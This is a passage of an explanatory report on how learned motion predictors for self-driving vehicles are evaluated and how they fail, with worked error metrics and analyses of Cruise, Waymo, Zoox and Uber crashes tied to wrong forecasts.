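# How learned motion predictors for self-driving vehicles fail when behaviour changes over time or the road type changes

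## What a motion predictor does and how its errors are measured

A motion predictor is a model that forecasts where other road users (cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians) will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent motion and, often, a map. A self-driving vehicle needs these forecasts because its own manoeuvres take time. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car covers 60 m in three seconds, so whether it can safely change lanes now depends on where other road users will be by the time it finishes. Learned predictors are usually neural networks whose parameters engineers fit to recorded traffic. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned predictors dominate the public benchmarks.

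Wrong forecasts have contributed to crashes on public roads. This report covers two of the ways forecasts go wrong. A predictor may keep the current speed or distance to the car in front constant in its forecast when the driver is about to do something else. Or it may apply a pattern from the roads in its training data to a different kind of road where that pattern does not hold.

### Between perception and planning

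In the traditional design, the software works in stages. Perception detects road users in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a tracker links the detections over time into a path for each road user. The motion predictor extends these paths into the future. A planner then chooses a course for the ego vehicle (the self-driving vehicle itself), ruling out any that could lead to a collision with road users at their forecast positions. Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, call this arrangement detect-track-predict and count it among the most common. Each stage is easy to debug separately, but errors in one stage can affect later ones. For example, if the tracker follows a "ghost", an object that does not exist, the planner receives a forecast for it.

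The main input is a track, a list of positions over the past few seconds, sometimes with speed and heading. Many predictors also use the tracks of neighbouring road users, since drivers react to the cars around them. A third input is a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop lines, typically cropped to within 50 to 100 m of the vehicle.

The output is usually several trajectories with a probability attached to each. A car in a lane marked for both straight on and left may do either, and until it signals or begins to turn, a single forecast would have to ignore one of the two or split the difference between them. How far ahead the forecasts reach, the horizon, varies between the public datasets that researchers use to compare predictors. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues give these settings:

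| Dataset | Recorded in | Past supplied | Horizon | Forecasts per road user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | United States | 2 s | 3 s | 6 |
| nuScenes | United States, Singapore | 2 s | 6 s | 5 or 10 |
| Argoverse 2 | United States | 5 s | 6 s | 1 or 6 |
| Waymo Open Dataset | United States | 1 s | 8 s | 6 |

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from separately trained stages towards end-to-end systems, in which engineers train the whole path from sensor data to driving plan together. Many of these systems keep recognisable intermediate steps. UniAD, which Guan and colleagues regard as a conceptual turning point, still detects, tracks and forecasts other road users, but its designers tuned those steps to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes a model trained end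 to end that retains explicit representations of objects and elements of the road layout.

Other systems output a trajectory for the ego vehicle itself. Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model that NVIDIA offers to developers, produces one from the video of up to seven cameras. Such a model need not also output a forecast for the car in the next lane, and without a forecast there is nothing to compare with what that car went on to do. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he was talking about his competitors. Whether or not a system outputs forecasts, the ego vehicle has to allow for what others will do. A wrong expectation can therefore still do harm, and it is harder to find when there is no forecast to check.

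### The constant-velocity model and a braking car

The simplest motion predictor needs no training at all. The constant-velocity model takes a road user's last observed position and velocity and extends them in a straight line:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(t+h) = \mathbf{x}(t) + h\,\mathbf{v}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the current position, $\mathbf{v}(t)$ is the current velocity (speed and direction), $h$ is the horizon in seconds, and the hat marks a forecast. The formula uses no information about the map or neighbouring road users.

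Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its driver starts to brake at 3 m/s² at the moment of the forecast. After $h$ seconds the car has covered $20h - 1.5h^2$ metres. The constant-velocity model predicts $20h$ metres, so its error is $1.5h^2$ metres.

| Horizon | Forecast distance | True distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 20 m | 18.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 34 m | 6 m |
| 3 s | 60 m | 46.5 m | 13.5 m |
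| 4 s | 80 m | 56 m | 24 m |
| 5 s | 100 m | 62.5 m | 37.5 m |

The error grows with the square of the horizon, so a forecast five times as far ahead has twenty-five times the error. This error is dangerous for a vehicle following behind, because the forecast places the braking car 37.5 m farther ahead than it will be.

### Measuring the error

The two most common measures condense the last column into one number each. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between forecast and true positions over all $T$ time steps. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step alone:

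$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_k - \mathbf{x}_k \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_T - \mathbf{x}_T \rVert$$

With one step per second, the braking car gives an ADE of (1.5 + 6 + 13.5 + 24 + 37.5) / 5 = 16.5 m and an FDE of 37.5 m. If the same forecast ends at three seconds, these drop to 7 m and 13.5 m. The ADE also depends on the sampling rate. At ten steps per second, the five-second ADE is 12.9 m because small early errors carry more weight in the average. An ADE from Argoverse, which has a three-second horizon, therefore cannot be compared directly with one from Waymo, which has an eight-second horizon.

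Some studies report the root mean squared error (RMSE) instead. They square the errors of all road users at a given horizon, take the mean, and take the square root. Squaring gives a few very bad forecasts more influence on the result.

When a predictor puts out $K$ trajectories, researchers usually score only the best of them. The minimum final displacement error is

$$\text{minFDE} = \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{k}_T - \mathbf{x}_T \rVert$$

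and minADE is the corresponding average. Definitions of minADE differ in a detail. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues take the average error of whichever trajectory has the best endpoint, whereas Abdel Madjid and colleagues take the lowest average error among the $K$, and the two need not belong to the same trajectory.

Scoring only the best of several forecasts can hide a large error in the most likely one. Suppose a predictor gives two forecasts for the braking car. One, with a probability of 0.9, has it continue at 20 m/s. The other, with a probability of 0.1, has it brake at 2.9 m/s², which is almost right. Over five seconds the minADE is only 0.55 m and the minFDE 1.25 m, although the likelier forecast ends 37.5 m from the car's true position. A planner that relied on the likelier forecast would get no benefit from the good one. Some benchmarks therefore add a penalty when the best forecast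 has a low probability. Brier-minFDE adds $(1-p)^2$ to the minFDE, where $p$ is the probability of the best forecast, and this raises the score here from 1.25 to 2.06.

Miss rate is the share of road users for whom none of the $K$ forecasts ends within a set distance of the true final position (2 m in Argoverse). The braking car would count as a miss with the constant-velocity forecast alone, but as a hit with the pair of forecasts. Waymo's version varies the permitted distance with the road user's initial speed and the horizon, and sets separate limits along and across the direction of travel. Two other metrics measure plausibility. The off-road rate measures how often forecasts leave the road, and the collision rate measures how often forecast trajectories run into each other.

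Average errors treat every road user alike, a weakness that changing the error formula doesn't fix. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) showed how much this can matter. They compared three predictors on Waymo's data: the constant-velocity model, a recurrent neural network (LSTM) that uses only a road user's own past, and MotionCNN, a network that also uses neighbours and the map. Waymo's prediction challenge scores only selected tracks with interesting behaviour, about 7% of the total. On the selected vehicles, the predictors ranked as expected, with a minADE of 3.89 m for constant velocity, 2.03 m for the LSTM and 1.48 m for MotionCNN.

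The ranking changed on the remaining vehicles. The LSTM came first with an error of 0.39 m, constant velocity came second with 0.64 m and MotionCNN came last with 0.81 m, even though MotionCNN had six attempts at each track and the others had one. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that the comparison was not quite even, because the LSTM had trained on all tracks and MotionCNN only on the selected ones. Still, someone choosing by the official score alone would have picked MotionCNN, which did worst on ordinary traffic.

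### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All of these figures come from open-loop testing. Researchers feed the first few seconds of a recording to the predictor and compare its forecast with the rest of the recording. The forecast has no effect on how the recorded cars move. In closed-loop testing, the ego vehicle acts on its forecasts, in a simulator or on a road, and its actions affect what it encounters next. Small errors can then compound. For example, a vehicle that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the car in front than the human drivers in its training data usually were, and it must make its next forecast from that position.

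Low displacement error on recordings may not mean good driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published displacement errors on recordings with simulator driving scores for seven driving systems. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a better score. With only seven systems, that correlation is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score. These errors concern the path each system planned for the ego vehicle, so the result applies to forecasts of other road users only by analogy.

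Recordings can still be useful for this purpose. NAVSIM, a benchmark that also uses recordings, checks whether a planned path would cause a collision, leave the drivable area or fail to make progress. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving performance on a partly different set of eight systems. The weakness of the usual test seems to lie more in measuring distance from what a human driver did than in using recordings.

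NVIDIA's open-loop tests of Alpamayo 2 Super also missed failures. The model had a minADE of 0.911 m over 6.4 seconds on 1,434 difficult recorded samples, but simulation in 913 reconstructed scenes revealed collisions and near misses. For this reason, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates alongside displacement errors at every half-second up to six seconds, to show how drift builds up.

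ADE can also measure different things in the two kinds of test. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) notes that in a closed loop, ADE measures how closely a simulated driver resembles the recorded human. Braking a second earlier than the human did raises the simulated driver's ADE, even though it may be safer.

### Constant state and constant rule

The constant-velocity model makes one kind of time-invariant prediction, a forecast in which speed, or the gap to the vehicle ahead, is the same at every horizon. (Dividing the gap, a distance, by the follower's speed gives the time headway, so a 30 m gap at 20 m/s is a headway of 1.5 s.) Learned predictors can produce such forecasts too. If most vehicles in the training data hold their speed, a network can reach a low average error by forecasting constant speed for every vehicle. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues suspected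 that the tracks outside Waymo's selection came largely from road users moving at constant velocity.

It is easy to confuse a constant state with a constant rule. Under a constant state the speed itself never changes. Under a constant rule the driver always responds to the same things in the same way, and her speed may change from one moment to the next as a result. Take a driver who likes to keep 30 m behind the car in front and finds herself only 20 m behind it, with both cars at 20 m/s. Suppose that her acceleration follows the rule

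$$a = 0.1\,(\text{gap} - 30) + 0.5\,(\text{speed of car in front} - \text{own speed})$$

in metres and seconds. She begins by slowing down at 1 m/s². If the car in front keeps its speed, the gap widens to 20.4 m after one second and 25.3 m after five. A constant-state forecast leaves it at 20 m throughout. That is wrong by 0.4 m at first and by 5.3 m at the end, although nothing about the driver's way of driving has changed. The intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how one car follows another, is a more refined rule of this kind.

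Either assumption can work well over a short horizon. A car's speed cannot change instantly, and a gentle acceleration or braking of 0.5 m/s² shifts the car only 25 cm from its constant-speed position after one second, but more than 6 m after five. The assumption of a constant rule usually holds for longer, because the distance a driver likes to keep depends on factors such as traffic density and road type, which seldom change within a second or two. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues find simple motion models acceptable when the horizon is short, uncertainty is low and the surroundings have little influence.

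Updating forecasts frequently also helps. One second into the braking example, the car has slowed to 17 m/s, and a new constant-velocity forecast from that speed is again off by only 1.5 m one second ahead. Errors may therefore stay small for a vehicle that constantly updates its forecasts and needs to look only one second ahead. Updating doesn't help a vehicle that must decide now whether to pull out in front of a car four seconds away, because it has to rely on the forecast it already has.

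The assumption of a constant state fails as soon as the speed changes. The assumption of a constant rule still holds when the speed changes according to the rule, but it fails when the driver's aim changes, for instance when someone who normally keeps a 30 m gap closes it to 10 m to stop another car from cutting in.

### Distribution shift

Another weakness of learned predictors is that they depend on the traffic in their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between that traffic and the traffic they encounter later. Standard testing hides this problem because researchers test predictors on a set-aside part of the same dataset. The results are a fair guide only if future traffic resembles the dataset. In *Robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles*, Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues (2024) say this condition is rarely met in practice.

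In a country that drives on the right, a car coming up on the left on a motorway is overtaking, and the driver in the right-hand lane carries on at the same speed. A network trained only on motorways may well learn that a car approaching on the left doesn't affect what a driver does. At the entrance to a roundabout, however, the car from the left normally has priority, and the driver about to enter slows down or stops. A network that applied the motorway pattern here would predict that she is in the middle of the roundabout when she is actually waiting at the line.

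Wang, Lavoie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shift, and this example contains all of them. The inputs differ, because vehicles at a roundabout are slower and their tracks curve (covariate shift). The outcomes to be forecast also differ, because they include more stops and turns (label shift). The relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed too, because drivers now give way to a car on the left (concept shift). More motorway recordings would not fix the concept shift, because they would only add evidence for the wrong pattern. A map that marks the roundabout could help, but only if the training data contain roundabouts from which the network can learn what the marking implies.

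Several public datasets cover a single kind of road. The highD dataset holds 110,000 tracks from six German motorway sites, and rounD holds 13,700 from three roundabouts in Aachen. A predictor trained on part of highD and tested on the rest could have a low ADE, but that ADE would not measure how well it predicts motion at roundabouts. Researchers can test a predictor separately on particular places, manoeuvres or road types, which Hagenus and colleagues call testing on slices. For shifts that no test anticipated, a vehicle can carry a runtime monitor, which warns during driving when the forecasts become unreliable.

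## Crashes in which the vehicle predicted wrongly

Wrong forecasts contributed to at least five cases on public roads in the United States between 2018 and 2025. Four led to recalls by the robotaxi companies Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. In the fifth, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A Cruise vehicle and a Zoox vehicle each hit a vehicle that their software expected to keep moving. Another Cruise vehicle stopped in the path of a speeding car because its software predicted from the car's lane that the car would turn. In Tempe, the software kept discarding its record of how the pedestrian had been moving. The error in Waymo's case, which involved a pickup truck being towed, is harder to classify.

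In these cases, a recall was a report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. Each company sent the report after it had already corrected its vehicles with a software update. The companies owned all the vehicles, so no one had to bring one back.

| Crash | Other vehicle | New software on all vehicles by | Report to NHTSA | Vehicles covered |
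|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, 3 June 2022 | Car speeding in a right-turn lane | 6 July 2022 | 26 August 2022 | 80 |
| Cruise, 23 March 2023 | Articulated bus | 25 March 2023 | 3 April 2023 | 300 |
| Waymo, 11 December 2023 (two crashes) | Pickup on tow, facing backwards | 12 January 2024 | 16 February 2024 | 444 |
| Zoox, 8 April 2025 | Car edging out of a driveway | 17 April 2025 | 1 May 2025 | 270 |

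The last column counts every vehicle with the affected software, whether or not it encountered the situation. The companies wrote these reports themselves, and they had access to the vehicles' data but also an interest in how the events looked.

### Motion assumed to continue

On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with no human driver ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus that had two sections joined by a hinge. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the robotaxi detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the robotaxi's lane, its rear section blocked the robotaxi's view of the front one. The bus slowed down shortly afterwards, but the software still calculated that the hidden front section was moving forward with the traffic and that the rear section would follow it. By the time the software commanded the robotaxi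 to slow down, a collision was unavoidable.

The rear section was in view the whole time and was slowing down, but the forecast relied on how the front section could be expected to move. The sensors could no longer measure the front section, so the software could carry the same assumption from one update to the next, however frequent the updates were. Even the constant-velocity model, applied to the rear section alone, would probably have done better, because each new forecast would have started from the lower speed.

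Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The fault mattered only if the robotaxi first detected both sections of the bus, the rear section then completely hid the front one, and the bus slowed down close to the robotaxi within the next few seconds. Cruise knew of no other collision with this cause. It had updated the software on its vehicles two days after the crash but did not disclose what it had changed. It might have changed how the software handled hidden parts of any vehicle, or only how it handled buses.

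Zoox's crash also involved a vehicle that stopped when the software expected it to keep going. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph (64 km/h), the robotaxi could make what Zoox calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. Zoox lists this prediction as the cause.

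On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, an empty Zoox robotaxi slowed and steered right because its software expected a car to move forward, according to the company's account in Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025). The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard, but the two collided. It may have steered right to pass behind a car coming from that side, though Zoox does not say so. In that case, it steered towards where the car stopped.

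Zoox's use of the word "confident" suggests that the problem was the probability attached to the forecast. A driver creeping out of a driveway could plausibly pull out or wait. If the planner receives a probability of 0.95 that the car will pull out, it may reasonably steer behind that car. At 0.6, it would do better to slow down enough to handle either outcome. Measures such as minADE ignore probabilities, so they would not distinguish between these two forecasts.

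Two days after the crash, Zoox confirmed through simulations and other analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It then resumed driverless service in areas where the maximum speed was lower. The company does not explain the threshold, but braking distance is probably part of the reason. Under hard braking, at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs 17.5 m to stop from 35 mph and 29 m from 45 mph. A slower robotaxi can therefore make the same wrong forecast and still have room to stop when the other car stops. Zoox tested its new software in simulation and on vehicles with human drivers, then installed it on all 270 vehicles nine days after the crash.

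### A pickup at an angle to its tow truck

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The truck was driving straight, but the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both Waymo vehicles were moving in the same direction as the pickup and only slightly faster. Nobody was hurt, and neither Waymo vehicle had a passenger.

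Waymo attributes the angle to the pickup's front wheels, which were turned to one side. The pickup was facing backwards, so these wheels were at the rear, and it never swung into line behind the tow truck the way a trailer does after a bend. In its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo says this "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles led its software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

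Neither document states where the software predicted the pickup would go. If it predicted that the pickup would move into line behind the tow truck, it would also have predicted that the lane ahead of the Waymo vehicle was about to clear, which would explain both collisions. A prediction based on the direction the pickup was facing could also have been wrong, since the pickup was not travelling that way. In either case, the software would have relied on a pattern of normal vehicle movement that did not fit this pickup. The error is hard to attribute to an assumption that the pickup's motion would continue, because the pickup kept moving in much the same way for several minutes, and extending its recent positions in a straight line would probably have put it about where it went.

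Waymo stresses that such a combination of vehicles is exceptionally rare and that both collisions were minor. But even a rare situation can cause repeated collisions when vehicles run the same software, as Waymo's did, because the next vehicle to arrive is likely to make the same wrong prediction. If a human driver misjudges an odd load, the next driver may well judge it correctly. Waymo began installing corrected software nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024.

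### A lane taken as evidence of a turn

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise vehicle began a left turn at a junction without a green arrow to hold back oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right into the Cruise vehicle's path, since both would be entering the same street. An emergency function that Cruise calls the "reflexive planner" braked hard to prevent a front-end collision. But the oncoming car then left the turn lane, went straight on and hit the right rear of the Cruise vehicle.

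Braking made sense if the other car was going to turn, but it left the Cruise vehicle in the path of a car that was going straight. Here the wrong forecast prompted a response rather than only delaying one. Under the correct forecast, braking would have been unnecessary and perhaps harmful.

Cruise argues that the other car's position in a right-turn lane reasonably indicated that it would turn right, and that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the less serious one. The company also cites the police report, which named the other vehicle as the "party at most fault" because of its speed in a turn-only lane. Cruise says this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 left turns of this kind by its driverless vehicles.

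A motion predictor has to forecast what drivers will do, even when they break lane rules, so deciding who was at fault does not settle whether the forecast was sound. The car's speed was also a clue that it might not turn. On a street corner with a plausible radius of 12 m, a car at 40 mph would need a sideways acceleration of about 27 m/s², roughly three times what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. It could turn only if it braked sharply first. Cruise does not give the distance at which its software made the prediction, so the car may still have had room to brake. Even so, given the combination of lane and speed, the forecast should have included going straight.

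The count of 123,560 turns shows that the crash was rare among left turns, but most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car in a right-turn lane. Cruise does not report how often the software would have predicted such a car's movement correctly.

Cruise began investigating immediately after the crash and reported it to NHTSA the next day. It stopped all its vehicles from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area in which they operated. On 6 July, it installed software that predicted better in conditions like these, and then gradually allowed the turns again. Cruise determined that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. It filed the recall only after NHTSA suggested this as a way to inform the public. In the report, Cruise concedes that its vehicle may not have "correctly predicted" the other car's change of path or reacted to it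 sufficiently.

### A pedestrian whose motion history was lost

The vehicle's successive forecasts before the Tempe crash are public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, obtained the recorded data from Uber and published a timeline accurate to a tenth of a second.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the test vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph in the right-hand of the two through lanes in its direction. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no pedestrian crossing. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

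Uber's software classed each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". As NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, the class helped determine the object's goal. If the software classed an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned the goal of driving along that lane. It then forecast a path from this goal and the object's tracking history (its earlier positions). An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no goal either, but the software could forecast her path across the road from her measured velocity as long as it kept classing her as a pedestrian.

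When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. For the purpose of forecasting, the object had only just appeared. This is how the forecasts for Herzberg developed:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the left through lane |
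| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so after a change of class the software usually forecast that Herzberg would stay where she was. If the class then held for a moment, the software had some history again, which it combined with the goal of following the lane to forecast that she would travel along the road. None of these forecasts had her walking across it. The Tempe crash therefore also involved the assumption that a lane determines a road user's route. The software never classed her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the software's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

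Her actual motion seems to have been simple. Judging by the NTSB's figures for her first detected position and the width of the lanes, she covered about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds before impact, an average of 1.6 m/s, or a brisk walk. If her pace was fairly steady and the position measurements were good enough, extending her track in a straight line would have predicted, well before she reached the SUV's lane, that she would enter it. The SUV was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before impact, and braking at 2.7 m/s², much gentler than emergency braking, would have stopped it in that distance.

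Even when the software recognised the danger, its forecast of where Herzberg was going may have been wrong. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it classed her as a bicycle again and predicted that she would travel along the SUV's lane. This forecast put her in the SUV's path, and the SUV could no longer steer around her.

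By then the SUV was about 22 m from Herzberg, and stopping in that distance required a deceleration of roughly 8.4 m/s². Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and, because it was worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator during it. After that second, the software calculated that even the maximum permitted braking would not prevent a collision. In that case, it was designed to sound an alert and slow the SUV gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

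The forecasts were only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated its braking system in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. In these simulations, the system avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

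After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its class changes. The revised software also brakes as hard as its limits allow when it can't prevent a collision but can reduce its force. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, but it is consistent with the distances above, which left room for moderate braking at that point.

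Keeping past observations would not have been enough to prevent every one of these crashes. Cruise's software had information from before the front of the bus went out of view and relied on it for too long. A predictor has to keep past observations but give more weight to new ones that contradict them.

### Whether the faulty components were learned

The companies did not disclose in any of the four recall reports whether the component at fault was a learned predictor, hand-written rules or a mixture of the two. Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2024 entered "NR", for "not reported", in the space for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's standard form, although both described the wrong prediction elsewhere on the form. Zoox used the space to describe the vehicle's behaviour rather than the mechanism that produced it.

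These crashes show that wrong forecasts contribute to collisions and which assumptions can lead to them, but they cannot show that learned predictors make these errors more often than other kinds. The release that introduced Cruise's bus problem could have contained a retrained neural network or a few changed lines of code. Neural networks are known to produce overconfident probabilities like the one in Zoox's case, but hand-built models can produce them too. The NTSB describes the loss of tracking history in Tempe as part of the system's design, so more training data would not have removed it, though a better classifier might have triggered it less often.

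In all four recalls, a collision prompted the company to investigate. The standard form also has a field for any warning that can occur before the defect takes effect. Cruise and Waymo again entered "NR", and Zoox entered "Not Applicable". None of them mentioned a runtime monitor.

### Freeway failures with a different cause

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 are tied to a type of road, but the stated causes do not involve predicting other road users. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists six events in April in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and seven vehicles that passed between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. It blames software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo returned to freeways with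 new software from 25 June. On 5 November, three of its vehicles entered another closed construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past police cars conducting a traffic break, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all lanes to hold vehicles back, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The vehicles could still use surface streets, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A further recall covered 4,488 vehicles and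 eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The traffic break is the closest of these events to a misjudgement of other road users, because a driver who understood what the police were doing would have stayed behind them, but neither Waymo nor the department has attributed it to a wrong forecast of their motion.

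## Highway traffic and the assumption of constant speed

Researchers can compare a learned predictor with a simple one by running both on the same recorded traffic, a comparison that crash reports don't allow. Highways favour the constant-velocity model because drivers there seldom stop or turn. A learned predictor is useful on a highway mainly if it can predict when a driver is about to speed up or slow down.

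### Three networks on unfamiliar highways

Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2021), in *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios*, compared three neural networks with the constant-velocity model. They used two datasets, the German highD recordings and NGSIM. NGSIM covers more than 9,000 vehicles on two California highways, I-80 and US-101, in dense traffic that sometimes came to a standstill. Each predictor received three seconds of a vehicle's motion and forecast the next five.

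Anderson and colleagues tested the networks' traffic forecasts on highways that were absent from their training data. They trained each network on I-80 and tested it on US-101, then swapped the two. They did the same with two groups of German highways, one to three and four to six.

Social LSTM is a recurrent network that uses a grid to take account of nearby road users. Social GAN learns by trying to produce tracks that a second network cannot tell from real ones. MATF (multi-agent tensor fusion) keeps track of where all the vehicles are relative to each other. Anderson and colleagues drew 100 forecasts per vehicle from each network and included all of them in the RMSE:

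$$\text{RMSE}(t)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}_i(t)-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i(t)\rVert^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of vehicles and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forecasts for one vehicle. The table gives errors in metres, averaged over the values at each second from one to five. The last row is for the researchers' own model.

| Predictor | RMSE, California | RMSE, Germany | ADE, California | ADE, Germany |
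|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 4.47 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 2.56 |
| Social LSTM | 5.17 | 3.64 | 4.10 | 2.42 |
| Social GAN | 3.76 | 6.91 | 2.85 | 3.03 |
| MATF | 3.41 | 4.74 | 2.50 | 2.11 |
| Kinematic model | 4.08 | 1.92 | 3.14 | 1.51 |

The constant-velocity formula ignores all other vehicles. MATF and Social GAN beat it in California, but all three networks had a higher RMSE than it did in Germany.

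On the German data, MATF had a lower ADE than constant velocity but an RMSE about 50% higher. This happens when most forecasts are good and a few are very bad. For example, a predictor that is 1 m off for 95 vehicles and 20 m off for five has an average error of 1.95 m and an RMSE of 4.58 m, close to MATF's figures. A network that forecast constant speed would not have made such large errors, so the German result is not by itself evidence that networks assume constant speed. The change of highway may have caused some of the bad forecasts, but Anderson and colleagues give no results for networks tested on the highways they were trained on, so its effect is unknown.

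The comparison also put the networks at a disadvantage in some ways. Social LSTM and Social GAN were designed for pedestrians. They received only two positions per second and MATF received five, although the recordings contained at least ten. These lower rates make it harder to detect the start of braking.

RMSE also penalises predictors for spreading their forecasts out. The mean squared error of a set of forecasts equals the squared error of their average position plus their variance around it. If the average position is exactly right but the forecasts typically lie 3 m from it, the RMSE is 3 m. To allow for this, Anderson and colleagues also measured the radius around the true position that contains a fifth of the forecasts. By this measure, Social LSTM was the best in California, at 1.70 m, despite having the worst RMSE.

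The spread does not explain the networks' poor German results, however. MATF's forecasts for each vehicle were nearly identical, so spread added little to its error. The constant-velocity forecasts must also have been spread out, because a fifth of them lay within 1.20 m of the true position in Germany, less than half their ADE of 2.56 m. With a single forecast per vehicle, the two figures would be equal. A plain constant-velocity forecast might therefore have had an even lower RMSE.

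### A driver with constant aims

The kinematic model in the last row of the table assumes that a driver's desired speed and desired gap to the vehicle in front stay constant during the forecast. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that both probably vary over time and treat them as constant as an approximation. The vehicle's actual speed and gap can still change in the model.

The model first assumes that the driver has nearly reached the desired gap and speed by the end of the three observed seconds, then adjusts its estimates of both to fit the observed motion. For instance, if a car has been slowing as it approaches a lorry, a larger desired gap fits its track better, and the model forecasts further slowing. At each 0.1-second step, the model calculates the gentlest series of accelerations that would bring the car to the desired gap and speed within ten seconds. It applies the first of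 these accelerations and repeats the calculation at the next step.

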